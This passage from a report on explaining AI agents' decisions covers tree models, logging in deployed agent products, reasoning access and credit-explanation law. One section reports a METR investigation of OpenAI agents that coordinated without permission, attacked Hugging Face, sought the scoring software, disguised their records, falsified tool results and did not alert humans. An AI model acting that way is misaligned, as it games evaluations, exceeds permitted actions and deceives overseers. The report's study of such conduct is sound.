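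A lender therefore has to measure the gap on its own loans. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reports that some banks and insurers do this with "challenger" models. They train an opaque model on the same data to see how much accuracy they give up, or to discover useful combinations of facts, while still using a readable model for decisions about customers. A lender has little reason to switch if the challenger is barely better. If it is much better, the lender can at least state how many extra bad loans and unnecessary refusals result from using the readable model.

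### What "decision tree" can mean in an agent

A supplier who says that its agent uses a decision tree could mean any of these:

- a deciding tree: ordinary software runs the facts through the tree, and the result is the decision
- a surrogate tree: a neural network or language model decides, and somebody fits a tree to imitate its decisions
- a drawn tree: a language model decides and produces a diagram of its own reasoning

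All three can look identical on a screen. A simple way to tell them apart is to check whether the agent could still refuse loans without the tree. If it could, the tree does not make the decisions.

### Agents with deciding trees

In the loan case, a language model could fetch the credit file, extract the two figures and pass them to the tree. The tree would return the refusal, and the model would write the letter. The tree would then be a faithful account of the decision step, but not of the steps around it. If the model copied 46% from another person's file, the software would apply the tree correctly to the wrong number, and the lender would still need an action record to catch the error.

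A language model can also help to build the tree. Yakushev and colleagues gave GPT-5 tools for splitting, pruning and editing trees, and let it improve a tree over up to 20 rounds. Each tree took at most 10 minutes and $0.30 to build. The finished tree works without the language model, so its decisions cost almost nothing and do not vary between runs. These trees beat tuned CART trees on 16 of the 17 datasets, but did worse than opaque models on most datasets. On the German credit data, their AUROC was 0.717.

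The person in charge can add instructions in ordinary language, for example that the tree should depend less on a protected characteristic or that higher debts must never improve an applicant's chances. The log of the tree's construction may reveal bad shortcuts, although Yakushev and colleagues note that the log offers no guarantees. The lender should still test the finished tree, which is much easier than testing a language model.

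Ordinary trees need facts in separate fields, so they can't read an applicant's letter. Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, replace the numerical tests with yes-or-no questions that a language model answers about a text. Their method builds the tree as follows:

1. It starts with a deliberately vague question and has a language model answer it for every training example.
2. Software calculates the Gini impurity of the "yes" and "no" groups.
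3. A language model compares the examples that the question sorted correctly with those it sorted wrongly, and suggests what distinguishes them.
4. The method rewrites the question accordingly and tries again, often 10 or 20 times, then keeps the version with the lowest impurity.
5. It repeats the process within each group, to a depth of two to four questions.

One resulting tree diagnoses tuberculosis from patients' descriptions by asking about symptoms such as coughing blood. With GPT-4.1 Mini answering the questions, the trees were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% when the same model reasoned freely. But the trees averaged only 73% across four small models, while a method based on word frequencies reached 80%. On short profiles of bank customers, the trees correctly predicted whether a customer would leave the bank 65% of the time, compared with 50% for free reasoning.

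This kind of tree has an explicit structure but opaque tests. A lender might include the question "Does the letter describe a temporary loss of income?" The applicant could see that the model answered no and dispute it, which is an advantage over an unexplained refusal. But nobody could see why the model answered no, and Grari and colleagues acknowledge that its answers may be wrong or inconsistent.

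Other researchers use language models to write the whole tree as program code. *ADRD* (2025) does this for driving decisions, and the resulting code can be run and inspected like any other program.

### Surrogate trees

Fitting a surrogate tree is much like learning a tree from past loans, except that the tree learns from the original model's answers instead of from what happened to the borrowers. The idea is old: *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) mentions TREPAN, which extracted trees from neural networks in 1995. The usual measure of success is fidelity:

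fidelity = cases where the tree and the original agree ÷ cases tested

The test cases must be new, because a large tree can memorise the cases it learned from. A high score may also mean little if one outcome is much more common than the other. If an agent refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants, a tree that approves everybody has a fidelity of 95% but is wrong about every refusal, so an auditor should also ask for the fidelity among refusals. In one experiment in *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), the original game-playing software took the same action throughout, so even a tree without any tests would have matched it perfectly.

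*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a proof that software can convert any model made of many trees, such as a random forest, into one tree with perfect fidelity, meaning it always gives the same answers as the original model. That tree may be far too large to read, and checking whether a given tree matches such a model is computationally hard.

Readability and fidelity often conflict. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model wrote formulas to imitate 32 medical models that it could query but not inspect. Its formulas explained 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for a human analyst's formulas. But they were also longer, typically 128 terms to the analyst's 42, and a doctor would struggle to follow either set.

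### Trees extracted from learned policies

Much of the research on surrogate trees concerns reinforcement learning, where software learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation). *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 17 works that use trees as surrogates for policies, more than use any other kind of model.

Imitating a policy is harder than imitating single predictions, because one wrong action can put the tree in a situation that the original policy never encountered and for which the tree has no training examples. DAgger addresses this by running the tree, recording the actions that the original policy would take in the situations the tree reaches, and adding them to the training data. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) refined this method and produced trees about a tenth the size of DAgger's.

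Farooq and Iqbal's decision trees for drones agreed with the original networks in 97.9% of test cases when given 50 carefully designed facts, such as the distance to the nearest target. With the drones' raw measurements, agreement was only 78.2%. Even at 97.9% agreement, a tree would match the network on 100 consecutive actions only about 12% of the time if disagreements occurred independently.

The trees were too large for people to follow, but a program could use them to check safety properties mathematically. It confirmed 16 of 18 properties, including a 1% limit on the probability of a collision, which it calculated as 0.3%. A proof about a surrogate does not automatically hold for the original, but simulations of the original networks gave results within 0.6 percentage points of the program's.

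A tree can also perform well while imitating the original policy poorly. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), one tree matched the original policy's actions only 54.7% of the time but scored higher than it in the Atari game RoadRunner. That tree would be a good replacement for the policy but a poor explanation of it. The opposite happened in Ms. Pac-Man, where a logistic regression surrogate with a fidelity of 82.9% played poorly. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses this mismatch by training surrogates to match the original's actions as well as to score points.

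How well trees perform in place of the original policies depends on the task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) limited its trees to a size of 1,024 and compared their scores with those of the original policies (higher is better):

| Task | Tree | Original policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 488 | 500 |
| Driving a car up a hill | −102 | −101 |
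| Landing a spacecraft | 233 | 149 |
| Running on two legs, like half a cheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walking on two legs | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The trees nearly matched the original on simple control tasks and beat it at landing, but their scores fell by almost half or more on tasks that required coordinating several joints.

A tree is also only as readable as its tests. Qian and colleagues' trees for video games use 16 features that a neural network computes from the screen. The features have no names, so a reader can check whether feature 7 is above a threshold without learning what it represents in the game. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to turn a surrogate tree into sentences. These are easier to read, but they will describe the tree rather than the policy wherever the two differ.

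### A surrogate for the loan agent

If a lender lets a language model decide on loan applications, the lender could fit a surrogate decision tree to several thousand of the model's decisions. The tree can use only the facts that the lender gives it. If the model also responds to an applicant's religion but the tree is given only debts and missed payments, the tree's predictions will differ from some of the model's decisions without showing why. If religion correlates with debts or missed payments, the predictions may not differ much.

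*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found a similar problem with using open language models to explain closed ones. Two models' predictions could agree even when the models relied on different parts of the input. A surrogate that predicts refusals well may therefore be useful for forecasting the agent's workload but unsuitable for explaining refusals to applicants.

The agent's inconsistency also limits fidelity. The agent refused the unchanged loan application in 84 of 100 reruns, so a tree that always gives the same answer can match at most 84% of those runs.

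### Trees drawn by the model

The FINOS framework recommends diagrams of an agent's reasoning, but a tree generated by the model shows only its stated reasons, and the branches not taken may be fabricated.

There is some evidence that language models can name factors that matter to their decisions. *LAMP* (2025) asked language models which factors they had used and fitted a simple model to those factors. The fitted model predicted how the language models' stated probabilities would shift when the text of a case changed. This supports using a model's own list of factors as a starting point, but it does not show that the list is complete. A missing factor is the main worry in the religion example.

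The lender can test an agent's tree the way it would test a surrogate, by running the agent on cases for every branch and comparing its decisions with the tree's. Suppose the loan agent draws a tree that refuses an application if debt payments are above 40% and otherwise approves it. In the reruns from the saved step, the agent approved only 31 of 100 applications when debt payments were 38%, and it referred 62 to a loan officer. The tree would have approved all 100, so it is wrong for 69 of them, although it gives the right outcome for the original applicant.

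Researchers can test a drawn tree more strictly if they already know the right one. *Pando* (2026) trains language models to make yes-or-no decisions according to randomly generated trees, each of which uses up to four of ten named facts. The paper uses these models to test methods for finding out what a model relies on, and researchers could also use them to test drawn trees. The paper does not claim that these models store their rules as trees, so even a drawing that predicted every decision correctly would describe a model's behaviour, but not necessarily the computation behind it.

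## What deployed agents record and show

Most of the methods described so far come from research papers and proposed standards. A deployed product may store much less than these methods allow, and may show people less than it stores. For example, the company that sells the loan agent could keep a full trace on its own servers, show the lender a list of tool calls and leave the applicant with only the refusal letter. The lender would then have level 1 (an action record) and the applicant level 0 (the outcome).

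### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues surveys 30 widely used general-purpose agents, chosen from 95 candidates: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Seven annotators filled in 45 fields for each agent, and a second person reviewed every entry. Each annotator was responsible for certain fields across all the agents, which helped keep judgements consistent.

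One field covers how users can see an agent's actions, such as live or as a recording. Ten agents gave users both detailed action traces and visible reasoning, which corresponds to levels 1 and 2. Six showed summarised reasoning without detailed traces of tool calls, so users could read why the agent acted but had little means of checking what it did. For many of the business platforms, public information did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs. Agents on these platforms often start automatically when an email arrives or a database changes, so there may be nobody watching.

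Another field covers usage statistics, such as how much of its working memory an agent has filled. Twelve agents offered no such statistics, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. These agents may still have had logs, because a product can have a detailed trace and no statistics.

Staufer and colleagues used only public information and did not test how the agents behaved, although they opened accounts and tried demonstrations where they could. They sent each company a draft and allowed four weeks for corrections. Only 23% of the companies replied, with substantive comments on 4 of the 30 agents. An empty entry may therefore mean only that a company's help pages lack detail. The Index uses "none found" where the annotators found no public information about a feature and "none" where they confirmed that it was missing.

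The Index describes products as they were on 31 December 2025. It leaves out single-purpose agents, such as the lender's, and agents that companies use only internally. It also has no field for what a developer stores about each run or how long the developer keeps it.

### Coding, chat and browser agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in a terminal (a window for typed commands) and normally asks permission before it runs a command or edits a file. Its entry in the Index describes its reasoning as visible but summarised, and says it also shows a list of the tasks it is working on. "Visible reasoning" in the Index can therefore mean a summary, and some of the ten agents with detailed traces may show only summaries.

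Claude Code also saves a log of each session on the user's computer. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening these logs to read the agent's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no reasoning text. This is one user's blog post, but it shows that a product can save less than it shows on screen.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent operates websites from a virtual computer that OpenAI runs. It asks the user to approve sensitive steps such as paying, and the user can watch critical actions live. The live view gives the user level 1 explainability during the run. Checking the run a month later requires a stored copy, and Staufer and colleagues do not discuss stored copies in their account of the product.

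ChatGPT Agent was also the only one of the 30 to sign its web requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from the agent. This gives the website a reliable record, which an investigator could compare with the user's account. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, websites cannot verify an agent's access without signatures. Six agents identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does, so a website's log would probably show them as human visitors.

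Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, gives the user little opportunity to step in once a task has started, which makes a record of the run more important. Staufer and colleagues describe Comet's autonomy and security problems in a case study, but not what its users can see of a finished run. They also mention that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent when it visited Amazon's site.

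### A business platform and a rule engine

Celigo sells a platform for connecting business software, and its customers can add AI agents to their automated processes. Celigo's guide to agent logs describes two main levels of detail. The basic log, which is on by default, records when an agent ran, which model and tools it used, whether each tool call succeeded, any errors and the cost. The detailed log adds full prompts, tool inputs and outputs, the model's output and a reasoning trace.

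A lender that kept the basic log could see that its agent had called the credit-file tool successfully, but probably not whose file the tool returned. One passage in the guide lists summaries of tool inputs and outputs, but doesn't make clear whether the basic log includes them. The basic log contains slightly more about guardrails, which are checks that can block or change what an agent receives or produces. It records which policy the guardrail applied, whether the request passed and what happened next. If a guardrail stopped the refusal letter, the lender could therefore look up the rule that stopped it, but not the rule behind the refusal itself.

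An account owner or administrator must consent to storing the content before anyone can switch on detailed logging. After that, anyone with permission to manage a particular process can turn on logging for it and read the results, including customers' data. The same permission lets them edit the agent and delete its stored logs, so an employee who set up the loan agent badly could remove the evidence.

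Celigo keeps logs for 30 days by default and for 180 days at most. If an applicant complained six weeks after a refusal, the log would already be gone under the default setting. The maximum is about half the 12 months that the Agent Audit Trail draft recommends for high-risk systems. Customers download the log of each run by hand, which is fine for one complaint but impractical for an audit of 10,000 refusals. A separate audit log records who changed an agent's settings and when. Comparing it with the log of a failed run can show whether someone changed a rule or a tool shortly before the run.

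DecisionRules offers the four-field explanation object described in the section on confidence estimates. Customers have to switch it on, and the company advises against doing so for every rule because the extra text makes each call slower and more expensive. The operator receives only the output (level 0) unless the feature is on, in which case they get level 2 and part of level 3.

The model fills in all four fields, including the phrases it is supposed to copy word for word from the input. Ordinary software could check that these phrases occur in the input, but not that they influenced the result. DecisionRules also suggests adding a switch that sends cases with a low probability to a person. That switch is a very small explicit decision tree, but it only determines who handles the case and doesn't explain how the model reached its answer.

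### The levels these products reach

In the table below, "not covered" means that Staufer and colleagues' paper or the maker's guide to the feature does not mention the point. The maker may describe it elsewhere.

| Product | What is stored | What the user or operator can see | What other people affected can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Session log on the user's computer, without reasoning text in McCanna's case | Summarised reasoning, task list, requests for permission (level 2, part of level 1) | Not covered |
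| ChatGPT Agent | Not covered | Critical actions, live (part of level 1) | Websites can verify its requests |
| Comet | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Celigo, basic log | Tools used, status, errors and cost | The same (part of level 1) | Not covered |
| Celigo, detailed log | Inputs, outputs and reasoning trace as well | The same, with permission (levels 1 and 2) | Not covered |
| DecisionRules, explanation off | Not covered | The output (level 0) | Not covered |
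| DecisionRules, explanation on | Not covered | Reason, probability, phrases and warnings (level 2, part of level 3) | Not covered |

None of these descriptions includes a list of rejected alternatives or an explicit tree for a decision that the model itself makes. Customers could build either one themselves on top of a platform.

The last column is nearly empty because the makers write their guides for the businesses that buy their agents, not for those businesses' customers. A loan applicant sees whatever the lender chooses to pass on, unless the law requires more. The applicant may not know that an agent was involved. For 21 of the 30 agents in the Index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. The business platforms generally leave this disclosure to the company that deploys the agent.

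### How model providers treat reasoning text

Most agents run on a model that another company hosts, so the agent's software can log the model's reasoning only if that company returns it with the answer. Model providers can return the raw reasoning text, a summary, an encrypted copy that the customer cannot read, or none of it.

| Models | Raw reasoning | Summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
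| OpenAI, hosted | Not available | On request | Yes, if OpenAI does not store the response |
| OpenAI, open-weight (gpt-oss) | Available | Not needed | Not needed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Available | Not needed | Only for passages that Anthropic withheld |
| Claude 4 and later | Not normally available | By default or on request, depending on the model | Yes |

OpenAI's guide for developers says the company does not expose the raw reasoning of its hosted models. Responses include a summary only if customers ask for one, and OpenAI may require them to verify their organisation first. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can return the raw reasoning of the company's open-weight models, which customers run on their own computers, and adds that the hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

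Anthropic has restricted access to its models' reasoning more over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide. Anthropic's later guide, *使用擴展思考進行構建*, lists Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview as returning no summary unless the customer asks for one. In every case, Anthropic also sends a signature containing the full reasoning in encrypted form. The customer's software sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped. McCanna reports that Anthropic keeps the key and that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full text.

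The evidence here is less clear for Google. The forum posts about rude summaries, mentioned in the section on reasons stated in words, suggest that Gemini 2.5 Flash also returned summaries, but they don't show what Google's current models return.

In *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025), OpenAI cites safety as its reason for showing only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic's reason, given in *확장된 사고를 통한 구축*, is to prevent misuse. Both companies also want to prevent distillation, which means training another model on a model's output. Raw reasoning is valuable for distillation, so withholding it also protects the companies' commercial lead.

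Anthropic also cites privacy, since reasoning can contain private information and encryption keeps it unreadable if a transcript leaks. The stated benefit of returning no summary is that the answer starts to appear sooner. None of these justifications concerns whether the reasoning would help explain a decision.

### What an operator cannot log

A lender that uses a hosted model from OpenAI or Anthropic can log everything its agent sends to the model, every tool call and result, the final answer, and a summary of the reasoning if the model returns one. One developer in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* found that only about half of the summaries requested from GPT-5 contained any text. OpenAI's responses also include the number of reasoning tokens, so the lender could record that the model produced 900 tokens of reasoning before refusing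 the loan, but not what that reasoning was about.

This also leaves a gap in the action record. When the loan agent decides, the model's input includes the credit file, the policy and any reasoning kept from earlier steps. The lender can store that reasoning only as an encrypted block, so even a log with every prompt and tool result lacks a readable copy of part of that input.

The encrypted blocks also complicate the reruns described in the section on alternatives. Suppose the lender saves the agent's state before the decision, deletes the missed payments from the credit file and lets the agent continue. With GPT-6.2 and later models, OpenAI's system removes any reasoning that came after an edited tool result. The rerun therefore lacks both the missed payments and the reasoning the agent had written since reading the file. If the agent now approves the loan, either change could be the cause.

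The lender could solve this by also leaving that reasoning out of the unchanged case, so that the two versions differ only in the missed payments. Neither version would then exactly match the original run. The lender's software should log the field in OpenAI's responses that reports such removals.

An outside auditor would also have to work through the lender's account, and so rely on the lender for access. Recent Claude models can read an encrypted block only if the request comes from the account that created it or a linked one. Otherwise, Anthropic's system drops the block and continues without an error message, so an auditor who reran the lender's cases from a separate account might never notice that the model was missing its earlier reasoning. OpenAI also removes reasoning that comes from another organisation.

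A lender that wants the raw text can use an open-weight model and log everything the model writes. The lender would still have to test whether the text gives the real reasons.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

Investigators of a July 2026 incident at OpenAI could read raw reasoning from the agents involved. Agents OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks had exchanged messages without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research access to the records for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning.

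The investigators could establish much of what happened from the recorded actions. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. They searched the transcripts for the actions matching a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

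To learn why agents joined, METR had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that did so during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Stated motive | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learn about or reach the software that scored their tasks | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
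| Help other agents | 21 |

The classifier labeled about 60 of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scoring, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' work. Someone who saw only the action record might reasonably have guessed that most were looking for the answers.

Many agents had tried to make their records look as if they had solved their tasks legitimately. In the cases METR saw, their reasoning also showed that they meant to deceive OpenAI's automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. An action log would show the attempts but not this belief, so a reader could easily conclude that the agents were trying to deceive people at OpenAI.

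Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR also searched all the transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. A reader could learn from the action record that no agent raised the alarm, but would need the reasoning to learn that a few had considered it.

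METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had deliberately falsified tool results. These cases were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little tendency to falsify their reasoning, and METR is not sure why. Records of an agent's actions are normally more reliable evidence than its reasoning, but only while the agent cannot interfere with the logging.

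The investigators also could not read everything themselves, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that about 5% of the agents in the incident also used. One of these analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third did not make clear that an action it described was deceptive. METR did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail, and it could not rule out that its analysis agents had deliberately misled it.

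METR also could not test the motives by rerunning the agents under different conditions, such as giving them solvable tasks to see whether they still joined the attack. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind most of the agents after the incident, and METR had no access to it. The counts in the table therefore show which reasons the agents wrote down, but not how many agents would have acted differently without those reasons.

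## How much explanation the law requires

METR's investigators could read reasoning that OpenAI does not show its own customers, but a refused loan applicant learns only what the law makes the lender disclose, unless the lender volunteers more. The law imposes two kinds of duty. A duty to log requires an organisation to keep records that an auditor or regulator can inspect later. A duty to explain requires it to tell the affected person something about the decision. Many of the relevant rules changed in 2025 or 2026, and some do not apply yet.

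### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases a department's duties on how much its software could affect people. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive binds about 97 federal institutions and covers any system that makes an administrative decision or helps an officer make one. It doesn't cover private lenders, so it would apply to the invented refusal only if a federal department ran the loan programme. It also excludes software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age. Software that applies a 40% debt limit written into a regulation might therefore be exempt, but an agent that reads a policy and weighs a credit file would be covered.

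The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the questionnaire that a department fills in first. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage scored determines the impact level: I up to 25%, II up to 50%, III up to 75% and IV above that. Another 41 questions cover safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80% of those points deducts 15% from its risk score. For example, a system with 95 risk points (56%) would be at level III, but the deduction lowers its score to about 81 points (48%), which is level II.

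Two recent reviews of Canada's directive on automated decisions led to changes in the duty to explain. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* criticised the directive for not making clear what a "meaningful explanation" was. After amendments in April 2023, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a published explanation of common results at the lowest level, and an individual explanation with every refusal at higher levels. The fourth review led to further amendments on 24 June 2025, which the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says were meant to improve transparency, accountability and testing. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI rules.

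The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft for those amendments, sets out these requirements:

| Impact level | Explanation | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | A published, plain-language account of how the system works in general | Software may decide |
| II | The same, plus an individual explanation with every refusal of a benefit or service and every regulatory action | Software may decide |
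| III | As level II | A person decides |
| IV | As level II | A person decides |

The adopted text numbers some sections differently from the draft, so a department should take the exact wording from the current directive. *SCITUS* lists "explanation capability" only from level III, but both the 2023 version and the draft require some explanation at every level.

In the draft, the published account covers the system's role, its input data, the criteria it applies, the results of any audits and the principal factors behind decisions. The individual explanation gives the reason for the decision, the principal factors that led to the system's output, and how officers used that output. Expert review, human involvement and senior approval increase between levels II and IV, but the individual explanation does not become more detailed. In the scoring example, dropping from level III to level II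 would let the agent refuse people by itself without changing what a refused client learns.

The draft imposes a separate duty to document decisions, which helps the department monitor its system. It also requires records of complaints and of cases where officers overrode the software. A client has no automatic right to see any of these records.

Bill C-36, which the government introduced on 15 June 2026, may impose similar duties on private lenders. *SCITUS* reports that the bill would require explanations of automated decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect", with penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue.

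### The EU right to meaningful information

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to private lenders. When a lender collects data for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, Articles 13 and 14 require it to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person request the same kind of information later. Article 22 restricts such decisions and, where it permits them, generally entitles the person to human intervention and a chance to contest the result.

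None of these articles contains the words "right to explanation". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears in Recital 71, and that recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. For years lawyers disagreed about whether a refused applicant could demand the reasons for their own refusal or only a general description of the system.

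The Court of Justice largely settled how much explanation the law requires on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her finances as too weak. An Austrian court found that she had not received enough information. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" included (Clyde & Co, *ECJ Ruling on Automated Decision-Making and Data Subject Access*, 2025).

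According to the summary by the Court of Justice of the EU, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in the individual case, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be a suitable way to do this. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so simply handing over an algorithm is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

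The Court cares about how the model used the applicant's data, so the lender would need evidence such as the reruns with altered facts, not just an action record of the loan refusal.

Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines with more detailed requirements on 21 April 2026 and took comments until 26 May. People would get a general explanation before the decision and a personal one on request. The personal explanation would list the data used as factors, the weight of each factor in that decision, the steps the algorithm took and any intermediate scores. A lender that uses a scoring formula can give those weights exactly, but a lender that uses a language model could only estimate the effect of missed payments, because the model has no readable weight for them.

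Regulators enforce these rights. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after its software refused credit card applications and the company did not adequately explain the refusals when customers asked (Clyde & Co, *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information*, 2025).

The GDPR rules on automated decisions have one large gap. If a loan officer genuinely considers each case and makes the decision, the decision is no longer fully automated, and the applicant may lose the right to information about the logic. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

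### The AI Act's separate duties

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. It treats software that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) points out, so the loan agent would qualify. Three of its articles concern records and explanations:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to spot risks and monitor the system. The article lists specific minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, not for credit.
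- Article 13 requires the provider, here the company that sells the agent, to make the system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output. The instructions must cover accuracy, limitations and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.
- Article 86 entitles an affected person to an explanation from the deployer, here the lender. It must be a clear and meaningful account of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

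Article 86 is the only provision of the AI Act that gives the applicant a right to an explanation. It also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output, so the lender could not avoid it by having a loan officer approve every refusal. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant refused by a fully automated agent would mostly rely on the GDPR.

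Article 12 leaves the technical details to standards such as the ISO/IEC and European drafts on logging. Under other articles, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Celigo keeps logs for at most 180 days, which is slightly shorter than any six-month period, so a lender using it would have to download its logs before they expired.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the obligations for high-risk systems, citing late technical standards and slow preparations in member states. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The obligations for stand-alone systems, including credit assessment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI built into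 regulated products. Articles 12 and 13 therefore do not yet bind the lender or its supplier.

It is less clear whether the postponement covers Article 86, which is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies rather than the chapter containing the requirements for high-risk systems. Before the amendment, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113 sets the dates, so a lender would need to check it before relying on the postponement.

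### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has long required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply whether a person, a formula or an AI agent refuses the loan. The lender must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them they can ask for those reasons.

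The official interpretation of Regulation B explicitly requires faithful explanations. The reasons in a lender's notice must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). A lender that uses credit scoring may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. One purpose of the notice is to discourage discrimination, and the paper argues that this only works if the notice gives the real reasons. Otherwise a lender could cite debts when it rejected the applicant because of their religion.

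The interpretation requires only modest detail. It does not set a number of reasons, though it suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender also does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Debt payments relative to income" could be enough, without the 46% figure or the 40% limit. An EU applicant would be entitled to know more about how the lender used the figure.

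For scoring systems, the interpretation accepts two methods of choosing the principal reasons, as well as others with similar results. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Here is an invented example:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
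|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 25 | 50 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 32 | 35 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 25 points short on debt and 10 short on missed payments, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 30 points short on debt and 35 short on missed payments, so missed payments are the main reason. Both answers are lawful, and a notice that lists both factors avoids having to choose between them. An agent built on a language model doesn't produce these points, so a lender that uses one has to find the principal reasons some other way.

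The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed complex models in two circulars interpreting Regulation B. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' claims, summarises the one from 2023, which said that a creditor using AI must still give specific reasons. "The model rejected you" is not a specific reason, and ticking a box on the CFPB's sample form is no substitute for the real reason. *Pramana* treats this circular as current, but the CFPB withdrew both in 2025 along with much of its other guidance. Regulation B and its official interpretation still require accurate reasons and contain no exception for models that are hard to explain.

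*Pramana* would link each reason to its source data and attach a check that an examiner could rerun. These could catch a wrong debt figure but not a false reason.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in 2024. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, a few weeks before the original law was due to take effect, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law covers decisions from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

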